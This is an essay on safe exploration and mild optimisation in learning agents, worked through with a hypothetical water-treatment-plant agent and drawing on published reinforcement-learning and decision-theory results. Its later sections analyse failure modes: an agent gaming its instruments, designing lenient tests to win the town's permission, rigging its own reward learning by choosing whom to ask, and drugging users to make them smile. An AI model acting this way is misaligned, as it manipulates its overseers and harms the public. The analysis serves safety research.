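People learning to control something dangerous usually do not try every state. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes a novice learning to fly a model helicopter. The novice repeatedly lifts it just off the ground and puts it down again, staying low enough that it would land safely if the engine were switched off. Similarly, skiers avoid slopes that lead into a valley without a lift.

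They call an exploration policy safe at level δ if, no matter when someone recalls the agent, the agent has a way of getting back to its starting point that it believes will succeed with probability at least δ. The agent then chooses the safe policy that it expects to yield the most exploration.

The rule has to apply to whole policies. Moldovan and Abbeel show that the same action can be part of both a safe policy and an unsafe one, so a list of forbidden actions isn't enough. The agent also needs to know a way back, not just that one exists. In one of their examples, two maps are equally likely, and each has a different return route from a certain place, so an agent that goes there won't know which route to take. Deciding whether a policy that meets the rule exists is computationally intractable (NP-hard) in general, so they use a stricter rule that a computer can check. Policies that meet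 the stricter rule are safe but may explore less than the original rule would allow.

They first tested the method on grids of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and on entering a square it sees the heights of the squares around it. They compared it with an explorer that gets a bonus for each unknown neighbouring square it would uncover and ignores whether it can get back. On one grid, this explorer drops into a place it can't climb out of and never sees the rest of the map. On another, the safe explorer at first rejects a move because it has found no way back, then sees more of the map and finds that the move is safe. On the same grid, the other explorer makes a safe second move but gets stuck on its third.

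In the last example the agent knows the risk exactly. A move east would be safe with probability 0.8, because only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the return. An agent that demands certainty never goes east, even though it has much more to discover there. An agent will go if its safety level is low enough, but the level has to be below 0.8 because the method overestimates the risk here by a factor of two.

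On randomly generated grids with walls, explorers with the safety rule uncovered more of the map on average than explorers without it. The same happened in a simulation of a rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars, using real terrain data. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much it learned by how far the entropy of its height map fell over 15,000 steps.

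| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| 0 (no safety rule) | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety rule soon got stuck in a crater, and even the most cautious rover with a rule learned more than twice as much. Among the rovers with a rule, more lenient rules led to more learning. The one that learned the most accepted up to a 30% chance of never getting home, which may be tolerable for a simulated rover, but no town would accept that risk to its water supply. Requiring certainty of getting home, a safety level of 1, was impossible because the rover could never be completely certain about the terrain. The table reports one simulated run at each safety level in a single area, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

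The method depends on the rover's ability to see ahead. Moldovan and Abbeel call it critical for safety that an agent can learn about states before visiting them. A rover that could sense only the ground under its wheels would have no evidence that it could climb an unvisited slope. At the plant, jar tests and reports from other towns serve the same purpose as the rover's cameras.

The rule also depends on what counts as home. If the agent's model of the plant describes only doses and outlet readings, the agent would treat a day of regime B in one district as easy to reverse, because the operators can flush the pipes and go back to A. That would not undo any illness or pipe corrosion that B had caused, but the model wouldn't include these effects unless the designers had thought to add them.

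### Staying close to the usual result

A company that already has a satisfactory way of working may care less about being able to return to a particular state than about limiting its losses while it learns. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) takes the existing policy as a baseline. It requires that at every moment, with high probability, the agent's policies so far have an expected total reward of at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have earned.

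Suppose the plant's usual regime earns 50 points a day and α is 0.1. The agent must keep its expected total to at least 45 points a day. Each day of the usual regime adds 5 points to its margin, and a trial day that might earn nothing uses up 45. The agent therefore needs nine ordinary days to make up for one day of the worst possible trial. The real problem is harder, because a bad trial can leave the plant in a poor state, and the usual regime may then earn less than 50 points a day for some time.

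Their algorithm works in periods of varying length. Before each one, it finds the policy that would be best if everything the agent is unsure of turned out favourably, then makes a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would earn. If the margin covers the worst case, the agent runs the new policy. Otherwise, it runs the baseline and learns from that data too.

Garcelon and colleagues prove that this caution does not harm learning in the long run. The agent's total shortfall against the best policy grows in proportion to the square root of time, as it does for the same algorithm without the constraint. Over a period a hundred times longer, the total shortfall is about ten times larger, so the average shortfall per step falls to about a tenth.

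The agents were tested on a simulated warehouse whose manager decides each month how many items to order. The best policy earned 0.603 per step on average and the baseline 0.565. At first, the constrained agent only followed the baseline. Once it had built up a margin above the required level, it began to mix in other policies and eventually behaved like the unconstrained agent. The unconstrained agent learned faster but often fell below the required level in the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps, while the constrained agent never did.

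The proof assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning here that every policy, even a bad one, eventually leads from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. It also assumes that the baseline's long-run performance is already known, which makes the constraint on average performance slightly easier to meet. Garcelon and colleagues explain how to relax this second assumption, but they leave open whether anyone can drop the ergodicity assumption when the agent acts in one continuous run.

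They find a stronger result for problems that come in episodes of fixed length, each starting from the same state. The number of episodes in which the agent must fall back on the baseline grows only with the logarithm of time. Jar tests fit this description well, since an operator can empty the jars and start again with fresh river water.

### Why the verdicts differ

These results look contradictory, but each rests on different assumptions about what the agent has to achieve and what can go wrong.

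| Work | Can mistakes be permanent? | What the agent has to do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Yes | Become optimal in every computable environment | It is destroyed or loses access to destruction |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | Yes, but it can often see them coming | Explore where a way back is likely | It learns more than an unrestrained explorer |
| Garcelon and colleagues | No | Approach the best policy and stay close to the baseline's reward | Caution doesn't hinder learning in the long run |
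| Carey (quantilizer) | Yes | Choose from the best fraction of trusted actions | It limits hidden harm but never tries what the operators never do |

The most important difference is whether mistakes can be permanent. Leike makes the same point about regret. In general environments, no agent can guarantee that its average shortfall, compared with a policy that knew the environment from the start, will fall to zero, because one wrong step can trap it. If the environment always allows recovery and the agent discounts future rewards suitably, asymptotic optimality is enough to guarantee this. So the kind of exploration that Cohen and colleagues find fatal is a good way to learn when every mistake can be undone.

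A second difference is how much the agent can know before it acts. An agent that gives weight to every computable environment can't infer from the first 99 overdoses what the next will do. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover assumes that it knows the rules of movement and is uncertain only about heights, so it can reliably work out from each measurement which squares it can leave. It can avoid traps because its designers gave it a correct description of what a trap looks like.

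Different experiments at the plant fit different assumptions. Jar tests are close to the setting Garcelon and colleagues study, where the agent can explore freely with little harm. A trial in a district is more like the crater, because corrosion and illness may last even though the water flushes out in a day or two. The only way to make the plant safe for an agent that had to become optimal in every computable environment would be to remove the dangerous settings.

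The results also protect against different things. Garcelon and colleagues' conservative constraint protects the reward that the agent measures. If the agent learned to game the plant's instruments, its measured reward would rise, and the constraint would give it more room to experiment. The quantilizer's limit covers harm that nobody measures, provided the operators rarely cause such harm themselves. It does this by keeping the agent close to what the operators already do, so the agent may never find out that regime B was better.

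## Does an agent with a modest goal need to learn less?

An agent that isn't allowed to try everything will leave some facts unlearned, but it may not need them. To find the best way to run a water plant, an agent has to know how all the possible ways compare. If it only needs a good way, it can stop at the first one it finds.

### Ten tries or a thousand

Suppose the plant could use any of a million dosing plans, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and one trial reveals a plan's value exactly. An agent that tries plans at random has a one in ten chance on each try of picking one from the top tenth, so it needs ten tries on average. For the top thousandth it needs 1,000. Neither figure depends on how many plans there are. But the number of tries needed to find the single best plan grows with the number of plans, and after 1,000 tries the agent has only a one in 1,000 chance of having tried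 it.

A modest goal also makes the search safer. If one plan in a hundred would ruin the plant, an agent looking for a plan in the top tenth has about a 9% chance of trying a ruinous plan before a good one. The chance rises to about 91% if the agent is looking for a plan in the top thousandth.

Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, develop a theory of learning to find a good enough option rather than the best one. They study bandit problems, where an agent sees only the reward of the option it picks. A standard method, Thompson sampling, draws one possible world from the agent's posterior and takes the option that would be best in that world. When there are a huge number of untried options, one of them is nearly always the best in the sampled world, so the agent keeps trying new options and hardly ever uses the good ones it has found.

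The satisficing version also samples a possible world, but it reuses the earliest option it has tried that comes within some tolerance of the best in that world, and tries a new option only if there is none. Suppose there are infinitely many options and each reward counts 99% as much as the one before. Thompson sampling then earns 0.5 per step forever, a total shortfall of 50 compared with always choosing the best option. With a tolerance of 0.1, the satisficing version falls short by at most 10. It makes nine failed tries on average, which lose about 5 in total, and then keeps an option that is on average 0.05 below the best, which loses about 5 more.

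### How many bits a target needs

Let Ã be the agent's target, the option it is trying to identify. In Russo and Van Roy's theory this is usually a satisficing action, one that is nearly as good as the best but easier to find. The information the agent needs is the mutual information I(Ã; θ), which is how far its uncertainty about the target would fall if it knew everything about the environment θ. If the target is the best of K equally promising options, that is log₂ K bits, or about 20 bits for a million options, and it grows without limit as K grows. If the target is the first option on a long list that falls in the top fraction ε, the agent needs only

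[−ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)] / ε

bits, however long the list is. The part in square brackets is the average information in one try, and dividing by ε multiplies it by the average number of tries.

| Target | Average tries | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 2 | 2 |
| Top tenth | 10 | 4.7 |
| Top hundredth | 100 | 8.1 |
| Top thousandth | 1,000 | 11.4 |

An agent that aims for the top thousandth of options instead of the top tenth needs a hundred times as many tries but less than three times as many bits of information. When good options are rare, the agent learns very little from a failed try, so it needs more tries to gain each bit. Counting bits therefore understates how much harder an ambitious target is to reach.

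Russo and Van Roy's main theorem includes both the number of bits and their price. If α is the weight of each reward relative to the one before, an agent's total expected shortfall is at most

(average shortfall of the target) / (1 − α) + √(Γ × I(Ã; θ) / (1 − α²))

The first term is the reward lost by settling for the target forever, and the second is the reward lost while finding it. The information ratio, Γ, is calculated by squaring the reward the agent gives up relative to the target at each step, dividing by the information it gains about the target at that step, and averaging the results over steps. The proof works because observations can't reveal more about the target than there is to know, so a limit on Γ also limits the total reward the agent gives up relative to the target over a given number of steps.

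The bound holds for every target, so the lowest value it gives for any target is also a valid bound. But Γ can be infinite for a badly chosen target, and the only harm it counts is lost reward, so it leaves out any illness a trial causes unless the reward accounts for it.

### The least an agent can get away with

Russo and Van Roy connect this to rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that covers compression with some loss of detail, such as saving a photo as a smaller file. The theory gives the fewest bits needed to keep the average error within a tolerance. They replace the photo with the environment and the error with lost reward. Their rate-distortion function R(D) is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to choose actions with an average lost reward of at most D.

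Regimes A and B are equally likely to be right, and the wrong one earns 60 points less. An agent with an average shortfall of D points therefore chooses wrongly with probability D/60. The least information it needs is 1 bit minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D/60.

| Expected points the town would accept | Least information needed (bits) |
|---|---|
| 70 | 0 |
| 85 | 0.19 |
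| 88 | 0.28 |
| 97 | 0.71 |
| 99.4 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 1 |

The jar test yields 88 points and 0.28 bits, exactly the minimum information for that score. The district and town trials also yield only the minimum for their scores. Going from 70 to 85 points takes 0.19 bits, and going from 85 to 100 takes another 0.81. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026), a paper on consumers with limited attention, explains that the easy improvements come first, so each further gain in accuracy takes more information than the last.

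An agent also needs to know only what affects its choice. According to *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026), to act without any loss, an agent needs to distinguish only situations that call for different actions. If it can tolerate some loss, it can treat some of those situations as the same.

### Letting the agent set its own target

In Russo and Van Roy's method, a designer has to specify the target, which takes some knowledge of the problem. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, have the agent work it out. At each step it looks for the target that minimises

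I(θ; Ã) + β × (expected squared shortfall of Ã)

given what it has learned so far. The designer sets only β, which says how many bits a given shortfall is worth avoiding. The agent finds the target with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which alternates between two calculations. One works out how often each option is the target, averaged over all the environments the agent thinks possible. The other goes through the environments separately and shifts probability towards options that fall only slightly short there, favouring those that are often the target elsewhere. The agent then picks each option with the probability that it is the target.

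At the plant, choosing the wrong regime gives a squared shortfall of 60², or 3,600. If β is 1/1,800, a mistake made with certainty counts as much as 2 bits, and the total is lowest when the agent chooses correctly 80% of the time, which is the accuracy of a jar test. After one test, the agent is 80% sure of a regime, and the same calculation gives a target that needs no further information, so it stops testing without having been told when to stop.

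Near β = 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it behaves more like Thompson sampling. Arumugam and Van Roy prove a limit on the total shortfall similar to the earlier one, although the target now changes as the agent learns. They also tested the method on simulated bandits with up to 250 options. With some values of β, the agent found the best option more efficiently than Thompson sampling did, even though Thompson sampling aims directly at it. They explain that if the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best option and the next best, only the best one meets it, so the agent still finds the best option while aiming at a target that takes fewer bits to identify.

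A simulation by Russo and Van Roy gives a clearer idea of the size of the benefit. An agent chooses among 400 advertisements for a website. Each has two known yes-or-no features, such as bright colours, and each feature has the same effect in every advertisement that has it. Each advertisement also has an effect of its own. The agent gets 50 tries, so it can't test most of the advertisements.

| Method | Average reward over 50 tries |
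|---|---|
| Satisficing, using the features | 1.21 |
| Satisficing, ignoring the features | 0.79 |
| Thompson sampling, using the features | 0.67 |

Thompson sampling learned which features were good but kept switching away from good advertisements. These averages come from 2,000 simulated runs, so chance doesn't explain the differences. But the agent's initial beliefs matched the way the simulation generated the rewards, and its observations had no noise, conditions that few real problems meet.

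### When the target is too high

How much less a satisficer needs to learn depends on how many options are good enough. In Russo and Van Roy's analysis of infinitely many options with noisy rewards, the upper bound on the agent's shortfall from its target grows roughly with the square root of 1/δ, where δ is the chance that a new option meets the target. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) notes that satisficing is the same as optimising if only the best option meets the threshold.

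An agent can stop learning if its goal is a fixed threshold that some option comfortably exceeds. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) describes a rule that Michel and colleagues published in 2022. The agent tries every option once. It then takes the option with the highest average reward so far if that average is at or above the threshold, and otherwise picks an option at random. Its total expected shortfall below the threshold then stays under a fixed limit, however long it runs. An agent measured against the best option has no such limit in general, because it has to keep checking the alternatives.

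The limit still depends on how far the best option exceeds the threshold. When that margin is small, halving it roughly quadruples the limit. The 2026 paper also extends the guarantee to options whose values change over time, but under extra assumptions, including that one option stays above the threshold throughout. That might not hold for a river that changes with the seasons.

### Thresholds at the water plant

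So far every try has been like every other, except in its reward. The plant's agent has to choose between tests that differ greatly in what they do to the town. It expects 70 points if it picks a regime without testing, 88 after a jar test, 97 after a district trial and 99.4 after a trial in the whole town. These scores leave out any harm to the people who drink the water. A satisficer accepts any plan that reaches its threshold:

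| Threshold | Plans that pass |
|---|---|
| 70 | No test, jar test, district trial, town trial |
| 85 | Jar test, district trial, town trial |
| 95 | District trial, town trial |
| 98 | Town trial |

A modest goal reduces how much the agent needs to learn, but it doesn't limit what the agent may do to learn it. With a threshold of 70, the agent can pick a regime without running a test. With a threshold of 85, it has to learn something. A jar test is enough, but the town trial also meets the threshold. A satisficer that chose at random among the plans that meet it, with equal probability, would run the town trial one time in three. Raising the threshold rules out the gentlest plans first and the most intrusive one last.

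Stuart Armstrong came to think the real problem with satisficers is that people imagine them doing the minimum required, when a threshold doesn't require that. In his example, an agent can satisfy its goal by pressing a button that makes one paperclip, or by doing something drastic and unrelated first and then pressing the button. At the plant, digging up every street to install sensors and then running a jar test would pass the threshold of 85, just as the jar test alone does. Designers who want the agent to do only what is necessary have to build that in separately.

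Armstrong had warned in 2011 that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser. A reader of his post gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its threshold only by doing this. A game-show contestant wants an expected nine paperclips. She tosses a coin, and if she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she could make herself a maximiser, she would refuse the nine, get ten, and so expect nine before the toss.

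Other definitions of a modest goal don't solve the problem of intrusive tests. A designer could cap the score, so that anything above 85 counts as 85. An agent maximising the capped score would choose the town trial, because that trial leaves the smallest chance of ending up with the wrong regime. *Aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs* proposes that the agent aim for an expected value exactly equal to a target. The jar test fits a target of 88 exactly, but the agent could also hit 88 by running the town trial and then going against its result about one time in five.

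### A forecast that does harm

Learning can leave a satisficer worse off even when the information is free and accurate. Suppose the plant has a proven regime, Y, which always earns 100 points, and a cheap regime, X, which earns 55 if the river stays clear and nothing if it doesn't. The agent thinks the river is as likely to stay clear as not. Its threshold is 50, and it picks with equal probability among the regimes that reach it. It can see a perfect river forecast before it chooses.

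| What the agent knows | Expected points from X | Expected points from Y | Acceptable regimes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 100 | Y | 100 |
| The river will stay clear | 55 | 100 | X and Y | 77.5 |
| The river will not stay clear | 0 | 100 | Y | 100 |

Without the forecast, the agent expects 100 points. With it, the agent expects 88.75, the average of 77.5 and 100. Good news about the river makes X acceptable, even though X is still much worse than Y.

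This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which covers only agents that will choose the best action once they have the information. The satisficer updates its beliefs perfectly but may not choose the best action.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares a maximiser that looks first to a government that gives each state the tax regime that is best for incomes there. Total income after tax is then at least as high as under any single national regime. If the government instead let each state have any regime that was good enough, the total could fall below what a single excellent regime would have produced. The forecast has the same effect on the agent at the plant. Bradley and Steele's *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2015) shows that Good's theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires.

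A designer can limit the damage by setting the threshold relative to the best available option. An agent that accepts any regime within 10 points of the best one available, as in Russo and Van Roy's version of satisficing, rejects X even when the river is clear. Free information can lower such an agent's average result by at most 10 points. Whatever it learns, it gets within 10 points of the best action, and by Good's theorem the best action is worth at least as much on average after looking as before.

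An agent with a fixed threshold has more trouble judging what information is worth. If it uses Howard's value-of-information formula, which assumes it will then make the best choice, it will expect 100 points with the forecast and get 88.75. If it puts its own rule into the formula, it will correctly value the forecast at −11.25 points. It may still look at the forecast, because 88.75 is above its threshold of 50 and it has no reason to prefer 100.

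An agent's mild rule can also distort its view of which tests are useful. Suppose an agent with a threshold of 50 is choosing between regimes A and B. After a jar test, which is gentle, the regime that looks worse still has an expected score of 52 points. Both regimes remain acceptable and the agent in effect chooses at random, so the jar test is worth nothing to it. A district trial is more intrusive, but it lowers the expected score of the worse-looking regime to 43 points, which rules that regime out, so the trial is worth the full 27 points to the agent.

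The agent could avoid both problems by deciding in advance to take the best action after any test. The forecast would then do no harm, and the jar test would be worth 18 points again. But the agent would be a maximiser whenever it acted on what it had learned.

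## Does choosing experiments for their usefulness bring strong optimisation back?

A mild agent can also become a maximiser when it chooses which test to run, before it acts on any result. If it has many possible tests, calculates the value of information for each and picks the highest, it is optimising strongly. This can happen even if the designer has restrained the agent's choice of regime, because that restraint may not cover its choice of experiments.

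### Searching for the best test

Choosing among three tests involves little search, but someone also has to settle the details of a trial. If the town has 40 districts, and a trial can run in any one of them for 1 to 30 days, at any of 20 doses and with any of 10 sampling schedules, there are 240,000 possible trials, compared with only two regimes, A and B. So the agent may search far more options when deciding how to learn than when deciding what to do.

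The search finds whatever scores highest. If the score counts only value of information, that is the town trial. Suppose the town also deducts 50 points for exposing the whole town to a regime that may fail, 5 for exposing one district, and none for testing in jars.

| Test | Value of information | Price of exposure | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar test | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| District trial | 27 | 5 | 22 |
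| Town trial | 29.4 | 50 | −20.6 |

The district trial now wins, and the town trial is worse than running no test at all.

The penalty for harm can be very inaccurate and still steer the agent away from the town trial. Before the penalty, the town trial is worth 2.4 points more than the district trial, so it scores lower once its penalty is more than 2.4 points above the district's. If the agent counted only a tenth of the harm, the town trial would score 24.4 and the district trial 26.5. The agent would have to miss about 95% of the harm before the town trial scored higher.

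But an agent whose score leaves out exposure ignores it completely. A designer might think a score that covers outlet readings, chemicals and staff time is thorough, but an agent using it would run the town trial.

### What the agent does with the result

Howard's value formula assumes that the agent will take the best action after a test, so it can lead a mild agent to run a more intrusive test than it needs.

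Suppose the operators run regimes A and B equally often, and the agent is a quantilizer with q = 2/3 that chooses between them. The better-looking regime makes up half of the base distribution, so the agent picks it with probability (1/2)/(2/3) = 75%. The agent therefore runs the worse-looking regime a quarter of the time, whatever the test showed, which halves the value of every test.

| Test | Net value if the agent takes the best action | Net value if it quantilizes |
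|---|---|---|
| Jar test | 18 | 9 |
| District trial | 22 | 8.5 |
| Town trial | −20.6 | −35.3 |

If the agent ranks tests by Howard's formula, it will run the district trial, exposing households to risk for information that it then only partly uses. If it puts its own decision rule into the formula instead, it will choose the jar test.

A milder decision rule doesn't always favour a gentler test. The satisficer with a threshold of 50 gained nothing from a jar test but 27 points from a district trial. But an agent that values tests as a maximiser would, and then acts by another rule, will often choose the wrong test.

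### Why the top of the list disappoints

An agent can only estimate what a test will be worth, and picking the test with the highest estimate favours estimates that are too high. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, which is also the title of a 2006 paper on it. A LessWrong post, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, explains the effect, and a reader of the post illustrates it with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on each box gives the number of coins plus an error, the difference between two dice rolls. One box is labelled 50, and its dice have one side each, so its label is exactly right. The other nine boxes each contain 45 coins, but their dice have 20 sides, and their labels range from 36 to 60. Anyone who takes the box labelled 60 gets 45 coins instead of the 50 in the accurately labelled box.

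At the plant, the jar test is like the box labelled 50, because operators have run it many times and know what it shows. Nobody has run most of the 240,000 trials, so the agent's estimates for them have large errors, and the highest estimate will probably belong to an unfamiliar trial. A quantilizer's base distribution instead keeps the agent close to what people usually do.

The post also gives the size of the effect when all the options are equally good and the errors are independent. On average, an agent will overestimate the best-looking of three options by about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimating error, the best-looking of 30 by about two, and the best-looking of 1,000 by about 3.2. So the longer the list an agent searches, the more it will overestimate its top option.

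The effect is smaller when the options differ in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, give figures for three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart. The table shows some of these figures, with distances and disappointments in standard deviations of the error.

| Distance between true values | Chance of picking the best option | Average disappointment |
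|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

They published the correction after a consultant pointed out that the disappointment figures in the original paper were wrong. For a distance of 1, that paper gave 0.22, less than half the correct value.

Under the curse, the top estimate is likely to be wrong, but this doesn't make the choice a bad one. Disappointment is greatest when all the options are equally good, when picking any of them does no harm. A careful agent can also correct for the curse by combining each estimate with its prior and discounting the uncertain estimates most. Readers of the post doubted that this solves the problem, because the agent also has to get the prior right. One reader expected even a superintelligence to face the problem, since the world is always more complex than any model of it.

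Satisficers also overvalue the tests they choose. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes a systematic overvaluation that arises whenever someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. If a satisficer looks through worthless tests and accepts the first with an estimate more than one standard deviation above zero, it will overvalue that test by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. This average stays the same however many tests are on the list, while a maximiser's error grows as the list gets longer.

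The bias can return after the trial. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, people who pick the treatment with the highest measured average and use that average as a forecast should expect the treatment to fall short of it. They may also have picked the wrong treatment. So if an agent runs the top-ranked trial and then adopts the top-scoring regime, errors can affect both choices.

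### Harm that comes with a high score

Unlike a random error in the estimate, an overlooked harm doesn't always become more likely when we search for the highest score. Suppose one trial in 100 has an unnoticed harm, such as a sampling tap that lets in dirt. If the harm is unrelated to a trial's score, the top-ranked trial will have it one time in 100, the same as a trial chosen at random.

Searching for high-scoring experiments makes harm more likely only when harmful experiments tend to score higher. They do at the plant, because a trial that involves more households is more informative and also exposes more people. The same is true of many experiments on living things or working systems, where the investigator learns from the effects on the subjects, but much less true of jar tests and studies of old records. The worry about strong optimisation therefore applies mainly to experiments that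 affect things people care about.

### When the model is wrong

An agent also needs a model of how each test works, and a wrong model can distort the ranking. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* that expected information gain uses the model twice, to predict how likely each result is and to determine how the agent will update on it. If the model is wrong, the calculation may favour an experiment that reveals much less than expected.

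Suppose that, according to the agent's model, a trial using pipe sensors would be right 99% of the time. But corrosion, which the model leaves out, makes the sensors misread, so the trial is actually right 70% of the time. The agent expects the trial to be worth 29.4 points and to provide 0.92 bits of information. If it follows the result, it gets 82 points on average, 12 more than it would get without the trial. That is less than a jar test is worth.

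The agent's beliefs also get worse. After the trial, it is 99% sure of an answer that is wrong 30% of the time. By the logarithmic score, its forecasts are one bit worse on average than if it had skipped the trial and stayed at 50%. Abdulsamad and colleagues warn that designs based on a wrong simulator can be counterproductive in extreme cases.

According to *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022), a wrong prior can also lead to a poor choice of experiment even when the information gain is calculated exactly, and errors in numerical estimates can make the ranking of experiments even less reliable. In the tests reported in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025), a method built to tolerate wrong models did about as well as the standard one when the model was right and tended to do better when it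 was wrong, which suggests that part of the loss from a wrong model is avoidable.

### Choosing evidence to get permission

An agent can influence later decisions through its choice of test even if it updates its beliefs perfectly. Suppose regime B starts out 50% likely to be right, and the town lets the agent run it only if that probability reaches at least 70%. The outlet instruments read better under B, so the agent scores higher with B whether or not B is the better regime.

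A jar test favours B half the time, and when it does, B's probability rises to 80% and the agent gets permission. But the agent could instead design a lenient test that always favours B when B is right, and favours B three times in seven when A is right. This test favours B about 71% of the time, and each time it does, B's probability rises to exactly 70%.

The agent therefore gets permission in 71% of cases instead of 50%, even though everyone knows how the test works and nobody draws a false conclusion from it. B is the wrong regime in 30% of the cases where the agent gets permission. Economists study such designs under the name Bayesian persuasion.

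After the lenient test, the probability of B rises to 70% in 71% of cases and falls to zero in the rest, so on average it is still 50%. The rules of probability guarantee that this average stays the same for beliefs about facts, but they guarantee nothing similar for an agent that is learning what its goal should be.

### Learning a goal while pursuing it

In one common approach, an agent learns its reward function, the rule that scores what it does, from people's answers and reactions. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study what can go wrong if the agent pursues the reward while still learning what it is.

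Their main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The first answer settles the child's goal. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the child gets 10 points if the goal is banking and 1 if it is medicine. Suppose the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child scores more by asking the mother, because her answer makes banking the goal, even though the child learns nothing new from it.

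Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right.

| Choice | Points if banking is the goal | Points if medicine is the goal | Goal the child ends up with | Points the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banking | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Medicine | 1 |

Asking the father is better whether the child should be a banker or a doctor, but the child still asks the mother because 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

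They call a learning process unriggable if the agent can't change the goal it expects to end up with. More exactly, let h be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and let R̄(h) be the average of the possible reward functions after h, weighted by their probabilities. From any point onwards, the sum

Σ_h P(h | π) R̄(h)

must be the same for every policy π. Otherwise the process is riggable. The child's process is riggable because this average is the banker's reward if the child asks the mother and the doctor's if the child asks the father.

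Uninfluenceability is a stricter standard. In an uninfluenceable process, the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent is learning and can't change. For example, if the parents always agree but the child doesn't know which career they favour, asking either of them reveals a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues also imagine an agent that must pursue whatever goal someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change what was written then, but if its goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the goal itself.

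A process can be unriggable and still open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal, so that it gets a point if its side loses. Either way, its goal is equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by reversing, because it is much easier to lose on purpose than to win.

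Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises expected reward never sacrifices reward with certainty if its learning process is unriggable. They also prove that, for any riggable process, some relabelling of the possible goals would lead to such a sacrifice.

They tested this in a simulation on a grid of twelve squares, where an agent could collect money for the banker's goal or a stethoscope for the doctor's, and lost 0.1 points with every step. They compared an ordinary learner, whose goal was whatever the first parent it asked said, with an agent whose goal was whatever the mother would say, even if it didn't ask her. The table shows both agents' scores, judged by the mother's answer.

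| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner did | Its score | Score of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known in advance) | Walked to the mother to ask, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (known in advance) | Avoided both parents and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asked the father, who was nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

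In the second case, the learner could predict the answer it would hear. But until it asked, its goal gave the two careers equal weight, and under that goal the money was worth more than the stethoscope.

The agent at the water plant could act in the same way if it had to ask staff what success meant. Suppose the manager would answer "good readings at the outlet", the health officer would answer "clean water at every tap", and good readings are easier to achieve. If the agent adopted the first answer it got, asking the manager would look like the more valuable experiment. A satisficer might also ask the manager. With the same points as in the child's case, a threshold of 5 would rule out asking the health officer and allow asking the manager.

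The experiments are very small, and few designers would let the first answer settle an agent's goal permanently. But Armstrong and colleagues think a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, and people usually want to be able to correct an agent as it works.

An uninfluenceable learning process doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation. If designers fixed an agent's goal in advance as the number of times its users smile, the agent couldn't rig what it learned about the goal, but it would still have a reason to give the users drugs that made them smile.

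### The ceiling on what a test is worth

A good counterargument is that perfect information about the regimes is worth only 30 points, so an agent that counts the points it loses by testing will never give up more than 30 to test.

The ceiling also falls as the agent learns. After a district trial, the agent is 95% sure which regime is right, and perfect information would add only 3 points. After a town trial, perfect information would add only 0.6 points. The system that used every resource to check its 1,000 paperclips would have stopped early if it had weighed those resources against the benefit, because the slight gain in certainty was worth almost nothing.

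An agent that chooses experiments for their usefulness also ignores questions like the age of the town hall, so in this respect it is milder than a curious agent.

But the ceiling depends on how much is at stake. Suppose the 30 points are for one year of clean water, and the town will use the chosen regime for 30 years without revisiting the decision. Perfect information is then worth 900 points, and each test is worth 30 times as much. The exposure still happens once, so the harm from it doesn't change.

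| Test | Value over 30 years | Price of exposure | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar test | 540 | 0 | 540 |
| District trial | 810 | 5 | 805 |
| Town trial | 882 | 50 | 832 |

The town trial again scores highest, even though the agent has counted the exposure, and it would do so for any period of 19 years or more. If the agent's valuations are right, the town might well accept a short risk in return for 30 years of better water.

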